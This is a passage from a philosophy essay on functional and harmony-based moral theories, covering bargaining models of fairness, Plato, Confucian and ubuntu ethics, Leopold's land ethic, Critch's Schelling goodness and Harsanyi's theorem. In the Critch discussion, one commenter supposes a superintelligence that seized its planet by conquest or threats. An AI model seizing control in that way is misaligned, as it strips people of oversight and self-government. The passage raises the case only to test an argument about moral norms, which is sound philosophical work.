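One result seems to favour equality. People sometimes make mistakes or try something new, and if enough of them do so at once, a society can shift from one convention to another. Young proved in 1993, as O'Connor notes, that equal division is the only stochastically stable equilibrium of the demand game. Roughly, this means that if mistakes are rare, a society will spend nearly all its time at equal shares over a long enough period.

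The game with demands of 4, 5 and 6 shows why. Suppose that greens and yellows share equally, and some yellows start demanding 6. Greens who demand 5 get nothing from those yellows, and once more than a fifth of yellows do this, greens do better to settle for 4. Now suppose that greens get 6 and yellows 4, and some yellows start demanding 5. Greens do better to settle for 5 once more than a sixth of yellows do this. So it takes fewer mistakes to undo the unequal convention than the equal one, because losing one unit out of six is a smaller proportional loss than losing one out of five.

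This gives equality a real but small advantage. If people make mistakes independently, a sixth of a large group will almost never make the same mistake at the same time, so an unequal convention might easily outlast the society. Yellows could speed up the shift to equality by organising a strike, though each striker would lose 4 units in every failed bargain until the greens gave way.

The advantage also disappears if one side has more power. Suppose greens get 2 units when a bargain fails, while yellows get nothing. Starting from equal shares, yellows will give in once more than a fifth of greens demand 6. But starting from the convention that gives greens 6, greens won't settle for 5 until more than a quarter of yellows hold out, because greens now lose less when a bargain fails. The unequal convention is now harder to dislodge, so random mistakes can favour the stronger group rather than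 equal shares.

### Binmore's answer

Binmore agrees that the game of life has a huge number of equilibria, and thinks this is why people have a sense of fairness. Groups need some way to choose an equilibrium, and our foraging ancestors had no leaders to do it for them. He suggests fairness began with sharing food as a kind of insurance. Two hunters who don't know which of them will come home with meat can both gain by agreeing that the lucky one will share. People then learned to imagine being someone else as well as being unlucky.

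This resembles the original position, which John Rawls used to work out what justice requires. He asked what social contract people would agree to if they didn't know what their place in society would be. Binmore thinks the idea appeals to people because they already use something like it, without noticing, to settle questions like who washes the dishes.

He also thinks that the outcome depends on enforcement. If some outside power would enforce the agreement, people in the original position would choose to maximise a weighted sum of everyone's welfare. Without one, the agreement has to be one that nobody will want to reopen after learning who they are. Binmore (2006), in *Justice as a Natural Phenomenon*, argues that this leads to an egalitarian rule:

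(Ann's gain)/(Ann's worth) = (Ben's gain)/(Ben's worth).

Each person's gain is what they get beyond their starting point, and their "worth" is a number reflecting how their culture ranks them in that context. Binmore cites psychological experiments in which people divide things in roughly this way, and anthropologists' reports that hunter-gatherers around the world share food, especially meat, fairly equally. He doesn't expect to find universal principles behind the social contracts that came after farming. Even the earlier evidence may not carry over to relations between groups because, as O'Connor points out, every known society uses gender and age to coordinate behaviour.

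The economist Robert Sugden, replying to Binmore's lecture, doubts that fairness works like this. When two drivers meet at a crossroads, the first to arrive usually goes first. Neither imagines being the other or compares their interests. They follow the rule because others do, and they come to rely on it, so they think it unfair when someone breaks it. Binmore answers that game theorists can understand an equilibrium either as what rational people would choose or as where evolution would stop. That explains why he can use the same mathematics for both, but not why evolution would have produced anything as elaborate as the original position. If Sugden is right, people can come to regard almost any established convention as fair, including one that gives greens 6 and yellows 4.

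Binmore assumes that people are self-interested and that foragers could watch each other closely enough to punish cheats. Seabright (2006), in *The evolution of fairness norms*, argues that a sense of justice would have given nobody an evolutionary advantage in such a group. Binmore can reply that being watched explains why people keep to a convention but not which convention they choose. This is a fair reply, though people could choose by any simple rule, as the crossroads example shows.

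Even if Binmore is right about how people choose, unequal shares can be fair under his rule. When greens and yellows divide 10 units, each side gets 5 if their worth is equal and both would have nothing without an agreement. If their culture ranks greens above yellows by three to two, greens get 6 and yellows get 4. The split is also 6 to 4 if their worth is equal but greens start with 2 of the 10 units and yellows with none, because each side then gains 4.

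Binmore also predicts that ideas of worth will change over time until the fair outcome matches the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that rational people would reach face to face using whatever power they had. In the long run, then, people will think it fair to divide things the same way they would have by bargaining with that power. This turns Alexander's claim that a compromise measures strength into a prediction about how moral opinion develops. Binmore says that fairness evolved as a way of balancing power and not as a substitute for it.

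So these models produce equal shares when some kind of equality is built into them, such as equal fallbacks, equal worth or the absence of visible groups. This is useful to reformers because it suggests that reducing differences in power may do more for fairness than preaching fairness does. But it doesn't explain why people are entitled to equal shares when those conditions are missing. *Coalition Dynamics as Morality*, an online essay, similarly concludes that members of an ideal coalition count according to what they contribute, and that anyone who wants more equality than that is adding a value of their own.

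Binmore would accept this, because he doesn't claim that equilibria make moral claims true. He says that neither he nor anyone else has a source of moral authority. In his view, people who want a different social contract can try to bring it about together, simply because they want it. This is much closer to the preference view than to the functional account. He also thinks it can be pointless to campaign for a reform too early. His example is opposing slavery in the ancient world, when even Aristotle believed that barbarians were slaves by nature. He may be right, if no one was ready to listen. But a functionalist who believes that slavery was wrong even then needs a reason that doesn't depend on whether ancient society was in equilibrium.

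## Harmony as a moral ideal

Such a reason might lie in how the members of a society treat one another. A master and his slaves can remain in equilibrium for centuries, but the master doesn't support the slaves as friends or good colleagues support each other. Plato, the Confucian tradition and some recent philosophers who draw on African thought judge a society by how harmonious its relationships are. In a harmonious relationship, different parties adjust to and support one another without becoming alike.

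### Plato on justice

Plato wrote the *Republic* in about 375 BC. Early in the book, Glaucon challenges Socrates to show that justice is worth having even for someone who gets nothing from it but suffering. Socrates looks first at justice in a city, where it should be easier to see than in one person. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People have different natural abilities, and a city does best if each person sticks to the work that suits them.
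2. A good city therefore has three classes: rulers who know what is good for the whole, soldiers who defend it, and farmers, craftsmen and traders who supply it.
3. A completely good city is wise, courageous, moderate and just. Its wisdom lies in its rulers and its courage in its soldiers. Its moderation is the agreement of all three classes about who should rule.
4. All that is left for justice to be is the principle that makes the other virtues possible, which is that each class does its own work and doesn't meddle in the work of the others.

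The last step works only if those four virtues make up all of a city's goodness, and Plato doesn't argue for that. The first step also supports less than he needs. It gives cobblers a reason not to build ships, but Socrates admits that a cobbler and a carpenter would do little harm by swapping jobs. He considers it ruinous for a cobbler to try to rule, but that follows only if ruling is a skill that cobblers lack.

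Socrates then finds the same structure in the soul. A thirsty man may refuse to drink. One thing can't pull in opposite directions at the same time, so appetite, which makes him want water, must be separate from reason, which holds him back. A third part, spirit, makes people angry with themselves when they give in to a shameful desire. In a just person, reason rules, spirit helps it, and appetite accepts this, so the three fit together like the notes of a scale.

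Plato compares this condition to health, but by health he doesn't mean survival, as Sidgwick thought Stephen did. He thinks even the ideal city will eventually decay, but that doesn't make it any less just. He would also object to the caste society, however long it lasted, because he wants to move children between classes according to their ability. But he wouldn't object to the farmers having no say in how others govern them.

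### Soup and sameness

The Confucian word for harmony is *he*. Chenyang Li (2008), in *The Philosophy of Harmony in Classical Confucianism*, quotes its classic illustration from the *Zuo Zhuan*, an ancient chronicle. When a duke praises a courtier for being in harmony with him, the minister Yan Zi objects that the courtier only agrees with everything the duke says. Yan Zi compares harmony to a soup, for which a cook combines fish and meat with water, vinegar, sauce, salt and plum, making up for what is lacking and reducing what is excessive. He compares mere agreement to seasoning water with water, which would make a soup nobody would eat. A good minister points out what is wrong with a plan the duke likes and what is right with one he dislikes. Confucius draws the same contrast in the *Analects*, where the refined person harmonises without seeking sameness and the petty person does the opposite.

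In Li's modern account, harmony is an active process that brings different things into balance so that each improves the others. Thaddeus Metz (2016) explains in *Confucian Harmony from an African Perspective* that Li distinguishes this from peace, agreement and conformity to a fixed order. Two neighbours who never speak are at peace but not in harmony, because neither improves the other. Li also thinks harmony occurs at every scale, from the parts of one person to the family, the state, the world and the universe. Someone who doubts that the universe is harmonious can still accept Li's advice about families and states.

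A gang whose members have different talents and criticise one another's plans seems to be in harmony too. The Confucian philosopher Xunzi recognised this difficulty when he said that harmonising with others in wickedness is mere fawning. But if we need to know what is wicked before we can recognise true harmony, harmony can't be the basis of all morality. Li could reply that the gang is out of harmony with the town it robs. This is a good reply, but it gives priority to the larger group's harmony whenever the two conflict, which is harder to accept when the smaller group is a religious minority.

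### Metz's relational theory

Metz (2011) bases his theory on moral ideas common in sub-Saharan Africa, especially those connected with *ubuntu*, a southern African word for humanness. A well-known saying is that a person is a person through other persons. Metz takes it to mean that we become better human beings by relating to others harmoniously. He doesn't claim that any African people has held his exact theory.

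Metz defines harmony as a combination of identity and solidarity, which together amount to friendship in a broad sense. People share an identity when they think of themselves as "we", take pride or feel shame in what the group does, and coordinate their behaviour to achieve shared ends. They show solidarity when they help one another out of sympathy and for the other's sake. Managers and workers may share an identity without much solidarity, while someone who gives money anonymously shows solidarity without a shared identity. Identity alone isn't worth much, as Metz illustrates in his chapter in Ukpokolo's *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017) with the example of South Africa's National Party, whose members had a strong common identity while they enforced apartheid.

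Friendship doesn't guarantee survival, since the happy society has plenty of it and will still collapse.

In that chapter, Metz first says that acts are right insofar as they promote harmony. He then notes that the theory needs restrictions, because discord now might produce more harmony later. For example, a doctor might kill one healthy patient and give her organs to three others, who would go on to have more friendships between them than she would have had. Metz therefore says that we should honour friendly relationships and not simply produce as many as possible. His test is roughly this:

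An act is wrong to the extent that it fails to respect friendly relationships or people's capacity for them.

If harmony is the moral ideal, deception is wrong because the deceiver sets himself apart from his victim and gets her to serve his ends when he could have cooperated with her. A utilitarian would instead point to the harm deception does, and a Kantian to the damage to the victim's autonomy.

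Metz's test allows people to treat someone in a very unfriendly way if this is necessary to protect or compensate the victims of that person's comparable unfriendliness. The police may therefore shoot a man to stop him from killing, but not merely because he killed someone last year and is running away. Metz criticises South Africa's Constitutional Court for allowing the police to shoot in the second case if they have no other way to arrest him.

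### Land reform in South Africa

When apartheid ended in 1994, white people made up about 10 per cent of South Africa's population and held nearly 90 per cent of its land because of forcible expropriation. By the time Metz wrote, the government had admitted it would miss its target of returning 30 per cent of white-held land by 2014. The ruling party also said 90 per cent of the returned land was not productive.

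Someone who thinks whatever is stable is right would ask only which arrangement would last, so what people were owed would depend on how much disruption they could threaten. The owners could keep everything if the dispossessed were too weak to cause trouble, but if unrest became serious, the state should transfer enough land to end it.

Metz argues that what white South African landowners owe depends on what black people would have had if whites had arrived and treated them as they should have, by sharing technology, mining profits and political power. On that standard the landowners owe a great deal, even if black people would have been poorer had whites never come. He thinks two arguments he has often heard use the wrong comparison. Some white South Africans say that they owe nothing because black people would have been poorer without them. Some black South Africans reply that they would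 have been richer, or that justice requires returning the land to its original owners in any case.

But seizing land is an unfriendly act, so Metz thinks it is justified only if it helps the people who were dispossessed. He doubts that mass seizures like those in Zimbabwe would help, because new farmers need money and training that the state was already failing to provide. He suggests that the state limit land ownership to perhaps 75 years and support new black farmers in the meantime. He also suggests that white farmers apologise, teach their skills and transfer some fertile land immediately.

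Yan Zi's cook makes up for deficiencies and reduces excess, so a Confucian would probably also reject both the existing distribution and the expulsion of the white farmers. A countryside that was quiet because the dispossessed were afraid to complain would not be harmonious. But the soup image doesn't explain why land should go to people whose families lost it rather than to other poor people. Metz's theory does, because it takes past wrongs into account.

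Metz's verdict also depends on a prediction about farming. If land seizures would help the dispossessed, his test would permit them, even if they made the country less stable. And if the state could provide better training but doesn't, that failure shouldn't excuse leaving the land with its current owners. Metz can reply that the state also has a duty to provide the training.

### Does harmony reward conformity?

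Karl Popper argued in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that Plato used the word "justice" for rigid class rule. In Plato's city, a farmer who wants a share in government is unjust for wanting it, whereas most people think justice involves some kind of equal treatment. Popper thought Plato's real standard was the interest of the state, and that Plato hoped to stop political change altogether.

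Plato's defenders can reply that his rulers own no private property, that women can rule, and that the city aims at the happiness of the whole rather than of one class. But the rulers also teach everyone a myth in which a god mixed gold into the souls of rulers, silver into those of soldiers, and iron or bronze into everyone else's. If the farmers could see for themselves that the arrangement was good for them, the rulers wouldn't need the myth.

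Liberal critics say that the Confucian ideal also sacrifices individuals to the group. Li concedes that Chinese rulers from ancient times to the present have suppressed people in the name of harmony. But he thinks they betrayed the ideal, because the classical texts require superiors to treat inferiors properly and harmony exists for the good of everyone. He also concedes that Confucian teaching about the family absorbed a bias against women, which he would replace with equal partnership.

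Yan Zi's rebuke to the duke supports Li, since a society that silences critics is like a soup made only of water. But someone still has to decide whether a particular critic helps or harms the harmony, and in the story the duke decides. *Soup, harmony, and disagreement* looks for ways in which harmony and freedom can support each other, but accepts that they may always come into conflict. Confucians can also accept that harmony sometimes requires rank, and that individuals must occasionally lose out for the sake of wider harmony. They would want to keep such losses small, but that may not reassure the people who suffer them.

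Anthony Oyowe makes a similar charge against Metz in *Strange Bedfellows*, arguing that a theory that puts communal harmony first can't support individual freedom and rights. Metz replies that Oyowe misunderstands how he derives them. Friendship requires people to come together and stay together of their own accord, so Metz thinks that enslaving or censoring people disrespects their capacity for friendship.

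This answers the charge for slavery and censorship, but other cases are harder. In his chapter in Ukpokolo, Metz tests theories partly by whether they can explain why it is wrong, other things being equal, to violate communal norms or to fail to marry and have children. He counts it in his theory's favour that it can, though a liberal would count this against it. In *Cross-cultural and Applied Ethics in the Light of a Relational Moral Theory* (2025), Metz admits that the case of a hermit poses some difficulty for his view, because we seem to have a duty to come closer to others. He suggests that the hermit may have a right to do wrong, so nobody may force him to come back, and that he may also have duties to himself that justify some solitude. Even given these replies, the hermit may still be open to blame.

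Metz favours a parliament whose members belong to no party and seek unanimous agreement, because under majority rule the same minority can lose every time. But if every law needed unanimous support, a few representatives who sympathised with the landowners could block land reform indefinitely. Metz could reply that they would be failing to seek the good of the public as a whole, but they would still be able to block the reform.

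### From relationships to persons

Metz argues that dignity depends on a person's capacity for harmonious relationships, using a case like that of a peaceful woman whom a government puts in solitary confinement. If dignity depended on being in such relationships, she would have lost hers, and it would be hard to say what was so wrong with keeping her there. In Metz's view, everyone whose capacity is above a certain threshold has equal dignity, including people who rarely use that capacity or use it badly.

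In his 2025 reply to critics, Metz agrees that the foundation of his ethic is respect for the capacity to relate, not harmonious relating itself. Discord can therefore be right, as when a peacekeeper shoots men who are trying to kill a woman because of her ethnicity. Metz also thinks that we can have strong duties to protect an ecosystem even if the ecosystem does not matter for its own sake, because individuals depend on it. The same reasoning would apply to a society.

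Metz can therefore condemn the sacrifice society more directly than Copp can. The miners have done nothing unfriendly, so forcing them into the mines violates their rights even if the society would otherwise fall apart. But the reason depends on what each miner is rather than on what keeps the system working, and it would apply equally to two strangers who met on an empty island. In Metz's theory, people should build a certain kind of community, but their duties aren't grounded in the community's needs.

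Critics doubt that he has moved far enough. In *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, Motsamai Molefe objects that a theory based on relationships fails to value individuals for their own sake. The appeal to capacity partly meets this objection, since it implies that a miner with no friends still matters. But she may object to an early death for reasons that have nothing to do with friendship, and it seems odd to say that killing her is wrong because she could have been someone's friend.

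Flikschuh (2025), in *How not to ground an African moral theory*, argues that Metz relies on the kind of metaphysics he claims to avoid when he derives people's moral status from properties they have. Metz at least needs to explain why the capacity for friendship gives people such worth. A functionalist could answer that no society can exist without this capacity, but that would not explain why a prisoner matters as much as everyone else, since a society can usually do without any one prisoner's capacity for friendship.

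## Who belongs to the system and what may be done to its members

If morality depends on what keeps a system working, it may not protect members the system could do without, or anyone outside it. Philosophers have argued most fiercely about expendable members in environmental ethics, where the system is a forest or a planet and its members include humans.

### The land ethic and the charge of fascism

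Aldo Leopold, an American conservationist, set out his land ethic in *A Sand County Almanac* (1949). He wrote that an act is right if it tends to preserve "the integrity, stability, and beauty of the biotic community", and wrong if it tends otherwise. The biotic community includes soils, waters, plants and animals as well as people. Most of these aren't agents, so the land ethic isn't quite a functional account, but it also bases what people should do on the condition of the whole.

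In *The land ethic*, the philosopher J. Baird Callicott traces the idea to Darwin. Darwin thought that early humans survived by living in groups, and that no group could hold together if murder, robbery and treachery were common within it. As tribes merged into nations, people extended their sympathies and rules to the new members. Leopold added ecology, which describes people and soil as parts of one community, and he hoped people who saw land this way would extend their ethics again.

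Leopold's essay begins by asking for respect for both fellow members and the community, but his maxim mentions only the community. Callicott gives a practical reason for this. Conservationists care about species, and often the most efficient way to save a rare plant is to kill the feral animals that threaten it. Also, in nature one creature's life depends on another's death, so killing can't be wrong there in the way it is among people.

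Wildlife managers shoot deer when a herd grows large enough to damage its surroundings. People are also members of the biotic community, and Callicott agrees that more than six billion of them are a dire threat to it. William Aiken concluded that, on Leopold's view, we would have a duty to eliminate 90 per cent of our own species. Tom Regan, a defender of animal rights, called the land ethic "environmental fascism" in 1983 because it seemed to require sacrificing individuals for the good of the whole.

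The charge is fair against ecological holism, which is Hassan's (2021) term in *Inherit the Wasteland* for the view that only the ecosystem as a whole has intrinsic value. If people matter only as parts of an ecosystem, the only objection to culling them is that it might harm the ecosystem.

Callicott denies that Leopold held this view. Leopold called the stages of ethics "accretions", meaning that each adds to the ones before. A woman who becomes a citizen of a republic still has duties to her parents, and in the same way a duty to preserve an ecosystem doesn't cancel the duty to respect human rights. Since duties that accumulate can also conflict, Callicott proposes two rules for ranking them:

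1. Duties that come from older and more intimate communities take priority over duties that come from newer and more impersonal ones.
2. Duties that come from stronger interests take priority over duties that come from weaker ones, even when this reverses the ranking under rule 1.

For example, parents should feed their own children before other people's, but they shouldn't buy them luxuries while other children in the town go hungry. Callicott also applies the rules to a dispute over logging that threatened the spotted owl in the American Northwest. Gary Varner had argued that a follower of the land ethic would have to vote against restricting the logging, because the loggers belong to a closer community than the owls do. Callicott answers that the owl faces extinction, while the loggers face a loss of income they could be compensated for. If the choice were between felling millions of ancient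 trees and killing thousands of loggers, he would spare the loggers.

That is surely the right answer, but it isn't clear that Callicott's rules produce it. He compares wiping out the owl and its forest to genocide. If an ecosystem's interest in surviving is that strong, he needs to explain why it doesn't outweigh the loggers' interest in staying alive. *On Callicott's Second-Order Principles* (2005) also criticizes the first rule because Callicott doesn't clearly explain how to identify and compare communities.

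The same trouble arises in a purely human case. Jean-Paul Sartre described a young man in occupied France who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother, who would despair if he left. Callicott thinks he should go, because the survival of France is a stronger interest than his mother's happiness. But if she were Jewish and the Nazis would murder her unless he helped her, Callicott thinks he should stay. France's survival is at stake either way, so her life must outweigh it. A better reason for him to stay is that he might save his mother but would hardly affect whether France survives, and this reason doesn't depend on which community is older.

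In the sacrifice society, the officials and the miners belong to the same community, whose existence is at stake. Callicott's first rule might require a miner's mother to hide him, but it doesn't require the officials to stop looking for him. According to the survey *Ethical Theories and the Environment*, Callicott later held that individual members, as well as the community, have intrinsic value. This gives the miners some protection. But if a miner's value can count against the survival of his society, then what is right no longer depends only on what keeps the society working.

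### The separateness of persons

John Rawls made a related complaint about utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept a painful operation now in return for years of good health. Rawls thought utilitarians reason about a whole society in the same way, so that a large enough gain for some people makes up for a loss to others. But the patient also gets the benefit of the operation, whereas a miner who dies at thirty gets nothing from the metal he leaves behind. Rawls concluded that utilitarians fail to take seriously the fact that people are separate from one another.

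This shows that other people's gains don't compensate me for a loss as my own later gains do, so we need a further reason, such as fairness or consent, to impose a loss on one person for the benefit of others. It doesn't show that imposing such a loss, as taxes routinely do, is always wrong.

The complaint applies at least as strongly to a theory that judges acts by the condition of a system. Martin (1991), in *Order Theoretic Properties of Holistic Ethical Theories*, puts utilitarianism and environmental holism in the same class because both define what matters morally as a property of a group that arises from its individual members. He thinks the environmental theories also can't explain many of our convictions about how to treat people, because they start from non-moral facts. A utilitarian who sends the miner to his death still counts his suffering as bad in itself, whereas someone who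 cares only about the stability of the society has no reason to count it unless it leads to unrest.

A functionalist could reply that the society both bears the loss and gets the gain. It loses a few miners, as a body might lose a tooth, and survives. But this reply works only if something can be good for the society itself and not just for the people in it.

### Can a whole have interests if it feels nothing?

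Callicott concedes that nobody can sympathise with a society, because it has no feelings. But he points out that Hume and Darwin also recognised feelings such as patriotism, which are about the society itself. This shows that people can care about a society for its own sake. People also care about ships and football clubs, though, and nothing matters to a ship, so their concern for a society doesn't show that anything matters to the society.

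Philosophers have examined the question most closely for plants and ecosystems. Dussault (2018), in *Welfare, Health, and the Moral Considerability of Nonsentient Biological Entities*, starts from ordinary remarks such as "nutrients are good for plants", which some environmental philosophers take literally. Varner, for instance, holds that an organism has an interest in whatever helps its parts do what natural selection preserved them for. Critics answer that oil is good for tractors in the same sense, but that oiling them serves the farmer's interest, not the tractors'.

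The usual defence is that a tractor's functions come from its users, while a plant's functions are its own. If that is the important difference, a society looks more like a plant, since nobody outside it uses it for anything. But a function can belong to a thing without making anything good for it. Dussault observes that a rock's ability to fall is also its own, and that falling isn't good for the rock.

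Dussault takes a deeper objection from the philosopher Wayne Sumner, who says that welfare is about how a life goes for the one who lives it, which is different from being an excellent example of one's kind. You might develop your talents to a high level and still wish, at the end of your life, that you had spent more time enjoying yourself. Dussault's example is a honeybee, which typically dies after using its sting. The sting's function is to protect the hive, so a bee with a defective sting functions worse but probably lives longer. If even an animal that may have feelings can function well without faring well, it is hard to see why functioning well should amount to welfare in something without feelings.

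This matters for the functional account because the miners, like the bee, die from doing exactly what their society needs. We can call the society healthy, but it doesn't follow that it fares well in any sense that could make up for their deaths.

Dussault accepts most of Sumner's objection but tries to save the idea that we can have duties to things without feelings. He suggests that plants and ecosystems have health but not welfare, and that having health may be enough to make something a candidate for moral concern. Even if he is right, such a candidate may have a much weaker claim than a person does. The functionalist's argument requires that a society's health outweigh a miner's life, which Dussault's proposal doesn't imply.

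*Is There an Ecological Ethic?* (Rolston, 1975) compares the balance of nature to a balanced budget. You can't spend money wisely for long without balancing your budget, but balancing it doesn't determine what is worth buying. On this simpler view, a stable society matters for the same reason Norton's ambulance does, which is that people depend on it, and those people include the miners.

Rolston reads Leopold as making a stronger claim, that an ecosystem has value and we ought to preserve it for that reason. He says ecology can encourage this judgement but no amount of research can verify it. It also isn't obvious that an ecosystem is a single thing that could have value. In *Duties to Ecosystems* (1987), he recalls that Frederic Clements, a founder of ecology, considered a plant formation a complex organism, and that the botanist Henry Gleason disagreed. Callicott acknowledges that ecologists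 no longer believe nature tends towards a fixed balance, so he rewrote Leopold's maxim to say that an act is right when it tends to disturb the biotic community only at normal scales of space and time. This may be a sensible limit on logging, but it makes normality the standard, so it faces the same objection as Durkheim's test.

### The gang and its victims

The land ethic includes so much that people might count for too little. Many functional accounts have the opposite problem: they leave people out. Sagoff, in *Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics*, asks what kind of community Leopold has in mind, and the same question applies to human groups. If the system is a gang, robbing everyone else helps keep it going.

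Callicott quotes Darwin's remark that robbery and murder within a tribe bring "everlasting infamy", while the same crimes against outsiders do not. Darwin thought this would change as societies grew, because once people sympathise with millions of fellow citizens they have never met, only an artificial barrier stops them from sympathising with foreigners. Hume similarly thought that the boundaries of justice widen when separate societies deal with each other for mutual advantage.

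These are plausible accounts of how moral concern has spread, but they don't explain why a tribe that profits from raiding its neighbours is doing anything wrong. A functionalist can appeal to the larger system that includes the neighbours, as Li could with the gang and the town, but the raiders can still ask why that system is the one that counts.

### Critch on Schelling goodness

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2026), in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, makes a relevant argument using an idea from the economist Thomas Schelling. Suppose you and a friend have agreed to meet in Paris tomorrow but haven't said where or when, and all the phones are down. You would probably go to the Eiffel Tower at noon, because you expect your friend to expect you there. If ten strangers were all trying to meet this way, you would be even more confident. More people would then be willing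 to walk there, which would further increase everyone's confidence. An answer that stands out in this way is called a Schelling point. It depends on who is involved, and a Parisian commented that he would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame.

Critch applies this to moral questions. Let Q be a question with a fixed set of answers, such as "Is stealing good or bad?", and let P be a population. The Schelling version of the question, S(P, Q), is roughly this:

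Which answer to Q would be most common in P if each member answered separately, and everyone knew that everyone was trying to give the most common answer?

He is most interested in a population that includes every kind of intelligent civilisation. Its members share no history or landmarks, so they must rely on what any successful civilisation would know. He also uses the answers "good" and "bad" in a modest sense. Calling stealing bad means that it counts against any plan that involves it, not that nobody should ever steal.

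Critch looks for norms that are scale-invariant, meaning that they help civilisations survive and grow when people apply them within groups, between groups, and between groups of groups. He defines stealing, roughly, as taking an agent's resources without permission in a way that predictably upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument then runs as follows:

1. It is easy to see why a civilisation would condemn stealing. Anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay where it put them.
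2. It is hard to imagine a civilisation that considers stealing good. Its members would have to spend a great deal on guarding their resources from one another.
3. This difference is easy to notice, even for very different kinds of minds.
4. Beings who are trying to give the same answer will expect one another to notice it, so "bad" becomes the obvious answer to give.
5. Therefore, "stealing is bad" is the Schelling answer among civilisations in general.

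A gang that condemns theft among its members but approves of robbing everyone else seems to be a counterexample. Critch replies that the gang already recognises the norm against theft but applies it too narrowly. Groups can be members of a larger system, which benefits from trade and suffers from conflict, so theft between groups is also theft between members of that system. The gang can also work out what most civilisations would say about theft, even if it goes on robbing people.

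Critch emphasizes that none of this means that stealing is bad. To call something Schelling-good is to predict what a population would say in an imaginary game of matching answers. People can know the Schelling answer without endorsing it or living by it. He says that in some communities where he grew up, anyone trying to match their neighbours' answers would have called premarital sex bad, although most people were having it. In the caste society, villagers playing this game, even those who privately disagreed, would probably say that it is bad for a farmer to own land. Critch speculates that "good" may mean something like whatever deserves encouragement from the point of view of minds trying to agree on norms, but his main argument doesn't depend on this.

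He also admits that the game can mislead us. Suppose 10% of civilisations call something good for a simple reason, 20% call it bad for a simple reason, and 70% call it good for a reason too complicated for us to follow. We might guess "bad" when the true Schelling answer is "good".

### What the commenters said

One commenter accepted that "bad" is the Schelling answer to whether stealing is good or bad, but thought the question was unnatural because a civilisation that robs outsiders would split it in two. Such a civilisation would expect general agreement that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good. Critch agreed that dividing questions in different ways is important, but repeated that outsiders are members of a larger system. He conceded that "outsiders" might be the Schelling answer to whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders, perhaps because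 groups deal with outsiders less often. He also conceded that in some human groups the Schelling answer is that robbing outsiders is good.

His reply is convincing where groups meet often enough to gain from trade and suffer from feuds. It is weaker for a gang that robs travellers who will never come back, because the gang and the travellers hardly form a larger system. The commenter also noted that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales. Another commenter asked about stealing from civilisations that we can't affect by ordinary causes, and suggested that Critch had given no argument against it. This commenter hoped that successful civilisations would extend their norms to such cases, and Critch thought they eventually would.

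Wei Dai raised a different objection. He routinely shuts down the AI agents he uses to write code and takes back their resources. He imagined a whole civilisation like this, in which countless agents serve one central superintelligence that took over its planet by conquest or threats. Such a civilisation might think stealing is good, because asking permission wastes resources, or might never think about stealing at all. If so, the norm against stealing depends on having many agents with different values, and not every successful civilisation would arrive at it.

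Critch asked how often Wei Dai interferes with his agents. He said that if Wei Dai steps in after more than half of the tokens (small pieces of text) an agent produces, it is strange to call it a separate agent, and taking its resources isn't theft. If Wei Dai rarely steps in, Critch wanted to know why. Wei Dai answered that this missed his main point, which was that other civilisations may have no reason to treat stealing as an important question. Critch replied that he had arrived at stealing by studying the boundaries between agents and their surroundings, not by considering its importance to humans. He had noticed that agents which last tend to have their boundaries respected, and then looked for an English word for taking something across a boundary.

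Critch is right that his argument only imagines beings trying to agree and doesn't assume that real beings are doing so. But the imagined beings still need an easy starting point. If most intelligent life belonged to civilisations run by a single mind, it would be much less obvious that everyone else would answer "bad".

Another commenter asked why anyone should act on Schelling answers, and suggested that even the Schelling answer to that question is to follow your own moral sense. Critch largely agreed. He recommends taking these norms into account, partly because others will find it easier to cooperate with you if you follow them, but he doesn't think they should override everything else. The prospect of cooperation gives a gang a reason to stop robbing people it might want to trade with, but less reason to spare people who have nothing to offer. Critch suspects, though, that beings who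 might one day be powerless would want a norm of mercy.

Critch's definition of stealing causes a further problem. He deliberately excludes stable predation and parasitism because everyone involved can expect them, but victims can come to expect almost anything. A gang's first demand for protection money upsets a shopkeeper's expectations. If the gang comes back for the same sum every Friday for ten years, she will have planned for it, and by his definition the gang is no longer stealing from her.

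## Comparison with consequentialism

Consequentialism is the view that acts or rules are right according to the value of their results. If a shopkeeper has paid a gang regularly for ten years, a consequentialist can object simply because the payments make the shopkeeper poorer. The functional account can fit this definition, because someone could hold that the health of a society is the result that counts. It conflicts with the view of consequentialists who think results matter only because of how they affect individuals. The best known of these are utilitarians, who prefer whatever produces the greatest total welfare.

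### Harsanyi's theorem

Why should we add up people's welfare at all? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, point out that Mill and Sidgwick took this part of utilitarianism for granted. The economist John Harsanyi offered an argument for it. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, considers choices between prospects, meaning sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the version that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk present, his theorem has three premises:

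1. How good prospects are for each person obeys expected utility theory. That is, we can give each outcome a number, called its utility, so that one prospect is better for the person than another exactly when its average utility, weighted by probability, is higher.
2. How good prospects are morally also obeys expected utility theory.
3. If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good morally. If it is also better for someone, it is morally better.

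It follows that the moral value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals:

W = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ,

where Uᵢ is the prospect's utility for person i and each weight wᵢ is a positive number.

To see why, suppose that Ann needs an operation, Ben needs a new roof, and neither is affected by what happens to the other. Their village will toss a coin to decide who gets help, and is choosing between two plans. Under the first plan, both are helped if the coin lands heads and neither is helped if it lands tails. Under the second, only Ann is helped on heads and only Ben on tails. Each has a half chance of being helped either way, so the plans are equally good for both, and by the third premise they are equally good morally. By the second premise, the moral value of each plan is the average of the values of its two outcomes. So if helping neither is worth zero, helping both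 must be worth as much as helping Ann alone plus helping Ben alone. The third premise also implies that moral value depends only on Ann's utility when nothing changes for Ben, and only on Ben's when nothing changes for Ann. Each person's contribution to moral value is therefore their utility multiplied by a fixed weight, and the same reasoning extends to any number of people.

This proof assumes that we can combine any outcome for Ann with any outcome for Ben. A functionalist might object that in a real society one person's outcome limits the outcomes open to others, since nobody can be a landlord without tenants. But mathematicians have proved a version of the theorem without this assumption, although the weights may then not be unique.

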